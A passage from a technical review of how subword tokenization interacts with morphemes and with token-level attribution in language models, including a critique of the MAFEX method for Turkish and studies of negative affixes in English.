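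Papaya also largely keeps a stem's tokens the same when the stem takes an ending, which matters more for explanations than for performance. Shrestha and Pradhan measured this consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, and Papaya scored 0.903 while plain byte-pair encoding scored 0.305. With a stable token for sarkār, an analyst could compare that token's scores across sentences that use different forms of the word. The control scored 0.902, but only because it breaks stems into the same small fragments each time.

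Matching morpheme boundaries more closely can also make prediction worse. Şakar's Morpheus, a small neural network that predicts boundaries in Turkish words, reached an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for standard tokenizers. But it used 30% more tokens than byte-pair encoding on raw bytes, and a language model trained on its tokens with equal compute had about 3% higher prediction error.

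Rathore and colleagues use a softer rule in SuTRA, their tokenizer for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Instead of forbidding merges across boundaries, it lowers their priority. If a pair of pieces occurs $f$ times and $\chi$ of those occurrences cross a boundary, its score is

$$S = f\left(1 - \frac{\chi}{f}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ starts at 4 and falls towards 0 as the vocabulary grows. At the start, a pair that occurs 1,200 times and crosses a boundary in 20% of cases scores $1{,}200 \times 0.8^4 \approx 491$, so it ranks below a pair that occurs 1,000 times and never crosses one. By the end, the score depends only on frequency, which lets common words become single tokens.

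SuTRA, a tokenizer designed around morphemes, reached an F1 of 0.59 in Hindi, compared with 0.48 for byte-pair encoding. Rathore and colleagues also report that it had the best F1 in Marathi, 0.617, but their listed precision of 0.354 and recall of 0.898 give only 0.51, which is below Unigram's score. Unigram also beat SuTRA in Gujarati. A morpheme-based tokenizer therefore doesn't always align better with morpheme boundaries than a purely statistical one.

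### Performance and explanation are separate questions

Alignment with morpheme boundaries may matter for explanations even if it is only weakly linked to performance. A benchmark measures the model's answers, which come after its early layers have combined the tokens of each word. A token-level attribution assigns scores to the tokens before they are combined. A model that receives un | h | appiness could answer as well as one that receives un | happi | ness, but its attributions would have no separate token score for the root.

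The weak links suggest that models recover words from poor splits, which the experiments on detokenization found more directly. If a model had to build a word's meaning from separately meaningful tokens, poor splits should do more harm than these studies found. They may do little harm partly because the resulting tokens are still informative. Haslett and Cai found that when two words share both a token and a morpheme, the shared token has the same form as the shared morpheme only 42% of the time with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 21% with GPT-2's. For instance, the token "enc" links "encodings" with "encodified" although it is not a morpheme. A model can learn such a connection from many examples, but a person who sees "enc" highlighted learns little from it.

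Recovery should be harder when a model has seen few examples of a word. Haslett and Cai found that, in languages with little text online, GPT-4's results on a broad knowledge test depended more on how informative the tokens were. They warn that these languages also differ in their similarity to English, which could explain the pattern. Rare words are also the most likely to be split, so token scores may be hardest to interpret for the words the model represents least reliably.

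Matching morpheme boundaries doesn't guarantee a meaningful attribution score either. In Busigin and Pinter's advance | d example, the token boundary matches the morpheme boundary, but a score on the "d" would not have measured the effect of the past-tense ending, because the model apparently processed the "d" as the start of a new word.

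## Assigning attributions to morphemes

When a tokenizer splits a word in places that don't match its morphemes, an analyst can try to convert the token scores into morpheme scores afterwards. *Beyond the Token* (Yağız and Horasan, 2026) proposes a method for doing this in Turkish, called MAFEX (Morpheme-Aligned Faithful Explanations). MAFEX can merge several tokens into one morpheme, but it cannot divide a token that covers parts of two morphemes.

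### How MAFEX works

MAFEX uses Zemberek, an open-source program for Turkish, to parse each word into morphemes. It then matches tokens to morphemes by the characters they cover and records the result in a matrix $A$, with one row per morpheme and one column per token. The entry $A_{kj}$ is 1 if token $j$ belongs to morpheme $k$ and 0 otherwise. Every token must belong to exactly one morpheme, so each column contains a single 1. Special tokens, such as those that BERT models place at the start and end of a text, get rows of their own.

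The token scores $\phi_j$ come from integrated gradients. Multiplying them by the matrix gives each morpheme the sum of its tokens' scores:

$$\phi^{\text{morph}}_k = \sum_j A_{kj}\,\phi_j.$$

Yağız and Horasan call this step a projection, and they prove that it preserves completeness. Adding up the morpheme scores and changing the order of summation gives

$$\sum_k \phi^{\text{morph}}_k = \sum_j \phi_j \sum_k A_{kj} = \sum_j \phi_j = F(x) - F(x').$$

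The middle step works because each column of $A$ adds up to 1. Every token's score therefore enters the total exactly once.

MAFEX then mixes the result with a masking score, which is the drop in the output when a padding token or similar placeholder replaces all the tokens of a morpheme:

$$S_k = 0.7\,\phi^{\text{morph}}_k + 0.3\,\bigl(F(x) - F(x \text{ without morpheme } k)\bigr).$$

The masking score is meant to lower the rank of morphemes that have no effect on the output. But the proof covers only the projection, and the final scores are generally not complete. If an output of 1 requires both of two morphemes, their masking scores add up to 2, as ablation scores do. The final scores then add up to $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.3$, although the output changed by 1.

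### A worked example

The Turkish word "Gelemedim" means "I could not come". In Yağız and Horasan's example, the tokenizer splits it into Gel | e | me | dim. They divide it into three units: gel ("come"), -eme (inability) and -dim (past tense, "I"). The matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the four tokens have scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10. The root, gel, has the highest token score, but the projection gives 0.40 to gel, 0.50 to the negation -eme and 0.10 to -dim, so the negation ranks first among the morphemes. Yağız and Horasan describe a similar result for a sentiment model, where integrated gradients highlighted the root and MAFEX highlighted -eme.

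Part of that change could come from how the word is split into tokens, because MAFEX merges the token scores after computing them. As with the split words discussed earlier, -eme can get a larger total than gel just because it has more tokens.

The projection also changes nothing when the tokens already match the morphemes. In the paper's first figure, the tokenizer splits a word meaning "reportedly, he will not be able to do it" into yap | ama | yacak | mış, with token scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Each token corresponds to one of the figure's four morphemes, so the matrix is the identity matrix and the morpheme scores equal the token scores. Yağız and Horasan use the figure to show MAFEX isolating the negation, but the negation token, "ama", already had the highest score before the projection.

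### The reported result

Yağız and Horasan tested MAFEX on 20 Turkish examples and four models. In each example, annotators marked the morpheme they considered most responsible for the prediction, such as the negation marker in a negative sentence. A method got a point if its highest score fell on that morpheme. The comparison included SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations on the input with those on a reference input.

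| Model | Integrated gradients | SHAP | DeepLIFT | Random groups | MAFEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 10% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 90% |
| BERTurk-Sentiment | 45% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 95% |
| Cosmos-BERT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 95% |
| Kumru-2B | 0% | 35% | 35% | 55% | 85% |
| Average | 13.75% | 8.75% | 8.75% | 55% | 91.25% |

MAFEX selected the marked morpheme in 73 of 80 cases, and integrated gradients did so in 11. But the 80 cases are not independent, because all four models received the same 20 examples. With only 20 examples per model, a single case changes a model's result by five percentage points.

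The random groups are a more serious problem for the comparison. This control sums token scores within groups that are similar in size to the morphemes but have random boundaries. Although it uses no information about Turkish grammar, it beat every token-level method in every model and averaged 41 points more than integrated gradients. The scoring probably penalizes token output, since random boundaries are unlikely to improve explanations that much. If the marked morpheme is -eme and the tokens are "e" and "me", neither token counts as correct, however high its score.

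The scores of zero also suggest this. Yağız and Horasan estimate that a random choice of morpheme would be right about 25–50% of the time. Even at 25%, 20 random guesses would all be wrong only about 0.3% of the time, but SHAP and DeepLIFT got every example wrong in three models. Special tokens could also have caused the zeros if they received the highest scores, which is how Yağız and Horasan explain the failure of integrated gradients on Kumru-2B. In either case, we can't tell much from the token methods' low scores about whether they found the right part of the word.

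It is also odd that the random groups succeeded in exactly 11 of 20 examples with all four models. The models presumably gave the tokens different scores, so the number of successes would probably vary if the control depended on those scores.

### What a better control would compare

MAFEX leads the random groups by 36 points, but this lead can't be credited to morphology alone. Yağız and Horasan define the control as a random matrix applied to the token scores, without the masking score. Masking a negation suffix can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the masking score might rank that suffix first even without the projection. They discuss using the projection alone and the masking score alone, but give no success rate for either.

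A fair test would compare real morphemes with random groups, each with and without the masking score. It would also judge integrated gradients by the morpheme that contains its top token, so that a token-level method could succeed even when a morpheme is split across tokens.

A matched control can change the conclusion of a tokenizer study. In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) built an Amharic tokenizer that gives words with the same consonantal root a shared token. A small model using it scored 9.1 F1 points higher at recognising names than one using byte-pair encoding. When they kept the segmentation but assigned the root tokens to words at random, the model still scored 4.3 points above byte-pair encoding, or 47% of the improvement. Only the remaining 4.9 points could be credited to the real roots.

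Real roots outperformed random ones by a similar margin in a second implementation, 4.7 points, but the finer segmentation lowered the score instead of raising it. How a word's label was read from its tokens mattered even more. In these small models, averaging a word's token vectors instead of using the first one changed the score by up to 13.4 points and reversed the comparison with byte-pair encoding. A study of morpheme attributions therefore needs to control for both the number of groups and the rule for combining scores.

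Even with better controls, the Turkish test would measure agreement with the annotators rather than faithfulness to the model. A poor sentiment classifier might label "Gelemedim" negative because of its root. An attribution that highlighted the root would then be correct, but the test would not give it a point.

### When one token covers two morphemes

The software's download page, PyPI's *MAFEX*, splits the same Turkish word more finely, into gel | eme | di | m. The suffix -di marks the past tense and -m means "I", but the tokenizer puts both into the token "dim". Since a column can contain only one 1, the projection has to give the token's whole score to one of the two suffixes. The paper's example avoids this problem by treating -dim as a single unit, but it then can't give tense and person separate scores.

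Yağız and Horasan assume that a text has at least as many tokens as morphemes. That assumption fails whenever the tokenizer keeps a complex word whole. Even when it holds, token boundaries may not match morpheme boundaries, as in "gelemedim", which has four tokens and, under the finer analysis, four morphemes.

English has the same difficulty. Suppose un | h | appiness has token scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Since "appiness" contains most of "happi" and all of "ness", several rules are possible:

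| Rule for "appiness" | Resulting scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the boundaries that tokens and morphemes share | un 0.5, happiness 0.5 | 1 |
| Give its whole score to the root | un 0.5, happi 0.5, ness 0 | 1 |
| Give its whole score to the suffix | un 0.5, happi 0.1, ness 0.4 | 1 |
| Divide its score by characters | un 0.5, happi 0.3, ness 0.2 | 1 |

The last rule gives half of the token's score to each morpheme, because four of its eight letters belong to the root and four to the suffix. It replaces the matrix of zeros and ones with one that allows fractions:

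$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column still adds up to 1, so the proof of completeness still applies. But it applies equally well to any other division. If a share $w$ of the token's score goes to the root, the scores are

$$\text{happi} = 0.1 + 0.4w, \qquad \text{ness} = 0.4(1-w).$$

The root ranks above the suffix if $w$ is greater than 0.375 and below it if $w$ is smaller. The total is 1 for every value of $w$, so completeness does not determine which ranking is correct.

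Dividing by characters has a precedent in a different task. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) compares two models whose tokenizers split the same text differently. It distributes the log-probability of one model's token among the other model's tokens in proportion to the characters they share. This keeps the total log-probability correct and counts no token twice, but it doesn't show that half of a token's letters account for half of its effect, as a morpheme score would require.

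Splitting a token's score in proportion to letter counts can also give strange results. If the tokenizer produces unh | app | iness, the prefix gets two thirds of the score of "unh" and the root gets one third, because "un" has two letters and "h" has one. The model looks up one vector for the whole token, and no part of that vector belongs to "un" or "h", so the attribution gives no basis for splitting the score.

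Keeping only shared boundaries is safer because it adds no information beyond the token scores. But it leaves many morphemes joined, especially in languages such as German, where Arnett and colleagues found that Llama 3's tokenizer misses most morpheme boundaries.

Reporting a score for each whole word avoids having to divide token scores among morphemes. In *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) measured which words push a model towards stereotyped sentences, and gave each word the average of its token scores. The Filipino word "nakikipagtalik" ("being intimate with someone") has five morphemes by their analysis but gets only one score, so the score doesn't show which affix mattered. Averaging over tokens can also dilute a strong effect.

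### Masking whole morphemes

An analyst can measure a morpheme's effect by changing the text instead of dividing a token's score. To test the prefix in "unhappiness", the analyst can replace the word with "happiness", tokenize the new text, and compare the model's outputs for the two versions. This works even when the original word is a single token. The result also has a clear meaning, since it shows how the output would differ if the writer had left out the prefix.

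MAFEX's masking score replaces a morpheme's tokens with placeholders, which gives the model a less natural input than deleting the morpheme from the text. For "Gelemedim", masking -eme leaves Gel, two padding tokens and dim, while deleting it leaves "Geldim", an ordinary Turkish word meaning "I came". Placeholders also can't mask -di and -m separately, because both are in the token "dim", but editing the text can remove either one.

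Removing a morpheme can leave a nonword or a word that doesn't fit the sentence. Deleting "-ness" from "unhappiness" leaves "unhappi", and correcting the spelling gives "unhappy", an adjective that doesn't fit in "Her unhappiness ruined dinner". Deleting the root leaves "unness". A Shapley calculation over the three morphemes would need outputs for these forms too, and the model's response to a nonword may be poor evidence about the original word. Single deletions that leave a real word are therefore more reliable, although their scores needn't add up to the total.

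The edit can also change the segmentation of the remaining text. If "happiness" is one token, the edit replaces three tokens with one, so the difference in output includes any effect of the new segmentation. Also running the model on "happiness" split as h | appiness would show whether that effect is large.

### Feeding the model a word cut at its morphemes

Another option is to give the model un | happi | ness directly, if its vocabulary contains those pieces. Each token then corresponds to one morpheme, so no projection is needed. But the scores apply to this segmentation, and the model may process the canonical one differently.

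Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, show that the difference can be large. They trained BERT classifiers to predict the sentiment or topic of complex English words. One version used BERT's normal segmentation. The other used the same vocabulary but cut words into stems and affixes, with a hyphen after each prefix. The table shows some of the words with the largest differences, and the probability that each version gave to the correct sentiment:

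| Word | Normal segmentation | Probability | Morpheme segmentation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superannoying | super + ann + oy + ing | 0.28 | super + - + annoying | 0.97 |
| overseasoned | overseas + oned | 0.22 | over + - + seasoned | 0.96 |
| applausive | app + laus + ive | 0.03 | applause + ive | 0.85 |

The model answers confidently and correctly when given over | - | seasoned, but it gets the normal version of the word wrong. Attribution scores for the split version would therefore be easy to read but would explain the wrong behaviour. The last row also changes the text, because it restores the "e" that the stem loses in "applausive".

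Across all the words, the gain was much smaller. The F1 score rose from 0.624 to 0.639 for sentiment, from 0.700 to 0.723 for topics in scientific articles, and from 0.664 to 0.701 for topics on Reddit. The morpheme version did better on rare and moderately frequent words, but the normal version matched or beat it on words that occurred more than 500 times. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that BERT stores the meanings of frequent words under their usual segmentation but derives the meanings of rare ones from their pieces. A new segmentation could therefore help with a rare word but make the stored meaning of a frequent one harder to retrieve.

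They also trained each classifier on its own segmentation, an advantage that an analyst lacks when feeding unusual tokens to an existing model. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models keep most of their performance on such input in English, but Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in many other languages.

Further training doesn't necessarily close the accuracy gap between canonical and other segmentations. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, each segmented in many different ways. In their most successful version, average accuracy on randomly segmented questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but accuracy on questions with canonical segmentation rose from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the gap grew slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0 points. Fine-tuning also produces a different model, whose attributions may not explain the original.

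Training a new model with a morpheme-based tokenizer has the same drawback, but it makes sense for someone who has not yet chosen a model. For Turkish, *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) provides tokenizer training code and intermediate model checkpoints, which researchers could use to compare attributions under several tokenizers.

### Negative affixes in English

Negative affixes are a good test of whether a model needs separate morphemes, because a short piece such as "un-" or "-less" can reverse a word's meaning. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) first tests how often tokenizers keep the affix as a separate token in 2,089 English words with such affixes. BERT's tokenizer did so for 52% of the words and Flan-T5's, which did best, for 75%. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "anticlinal" into antic | l | inal, which hides the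 prefix "anti-".

The models often recognised the negation anyway. After fine-tuning, BERT identified 94.0% of the negated words in a test set, while ALBERT identified 93.3%, although ALBERT's tokenizer preserved the affix in 74% of words. Truong and colleagues also gave three larger models instructions and two examples, and then repeated the test with a hyphen after the prefix or before the suffix, as in "un-intended":

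| Model | Affix kept, normal spelling | Accuracy | Affix kept, with hyphen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 89.0% | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 65.8% | 76.7% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 75.0% | 85.5% | 96.8% | 94.8% |

The hyphen helped every model, especially LLaMA-2. But it both changes the tokens and shows the model where the affix is, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the segmentation. For words in their normal spelling, Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between preserving the affix and recognising the negation.

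The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as negation. GPT-4 made 235 errors, but only 17% were on ordinary cases such as "immortal". Many others were on words like "downstairs" and "detach", which the list treats as negations because they express a reversed direction or action. About 11% were due to mistakes in the list, including "uncle".

Models can also fail to recognise negation when the affix is a separate token. Truong and colleagues attached affixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly". Although the tokenizers kept the affixes intact, the models recognised only 43–63% of the negative words. Most errors involved affixes such as "re-" and "a-", which are negative in some words but not in others. Conversely, Flan-T5 was 95.8% accurate on 330 words that have no negative meaning but begin or end with a token that looks like a negative affix.

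A morpheme parser has to distinguish a negating prefix from the same letters without that meaning. The "de" in "deserve" looks like the prefix in "decentralize", but it doesn't negate "serve". A program that matched prefixes from a list would score it as a negation, and the scores would still satisfy completeness.

Truong and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to Flan-T5. In selected examples of sentiment prediction, negative affixes had high scores when they made a neutral or positive root negative. When the task was to recognise negation, they saw no clear pattern. The examples included words whose affix was preserved, merged into a longer token, or broken into smaller pieces, and the model appeared to combine the relevant tokens in all three cases. A handful of heatmaps can't establish how common this is, but they are consistent with the accuracy results. The lack of a separate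 score for "un-" in a heatmap doesn't show that the model missed the negation.

Models may still have more to learn from these affixes. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) further trained models to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation. On a question-answering test, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the training used affixes and to 48.3% when it used single words such as "not". The affix data also had more distinct negative words (167 versus 36), which could explain part of the difference.

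### Activation heatmaps, sinks and template tokens

The projection doesn't work for activation heatmaps, because their values have no meaningful total to divide. Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on "appiness" and 0 on "un" and "h". Splitting the 6 evenly among the token's characters would put 3 on "happi" and 3 on "ness", although the feature may have fired because the model had processed the whole word "unhappiness". Showing one value for the word is more accurate than dividing it among morphemes.

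Morphemes are more useful for testing what made the feature fire. If it stops firing when "happiness" replaces "unhappiness", the prefix mattered, even though "un" was not highlighted. Other words can show whether the feature responds to the negating prefix or only to the letters "un". A feature for the prefix should also fire on "unkind" but not on "uncle".

Labels that mention morphemes need this kind of check. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists a feature whose automatic label describes "Russian morphemes, roots, and affixes". Its top tokens include О, ль and га, which spell the name Olga, and Александ, ров and на, which spell the patronymic Aleksandrovna. The token ров crosses a morpheme boundary, because its first letter belongs to the name Aleksandr. The feature may respond to Russian names, and its label may wrongly describe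 pieces of those names as morphemes.

Attention sinks remain a problem after projection. MAFEX gives each special token its own row, so a BOS token with 60% of the total attribution still has 60% afterwards. If "un" has a high score only because it is the first token, the projection assigns that score to the negating prefix, and a position effect looks like evidence about meaning. The analyst should therefore run the position-shift test before assigning scores to morphemes.

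Template markers have no morphemes to group. An analyst could split the role name "user" into "use" and "-er", but this would be pointless because the name is a fixed part of the format. Morphemes can help only after the analyst has traced a marker's activation back to the words of the request.
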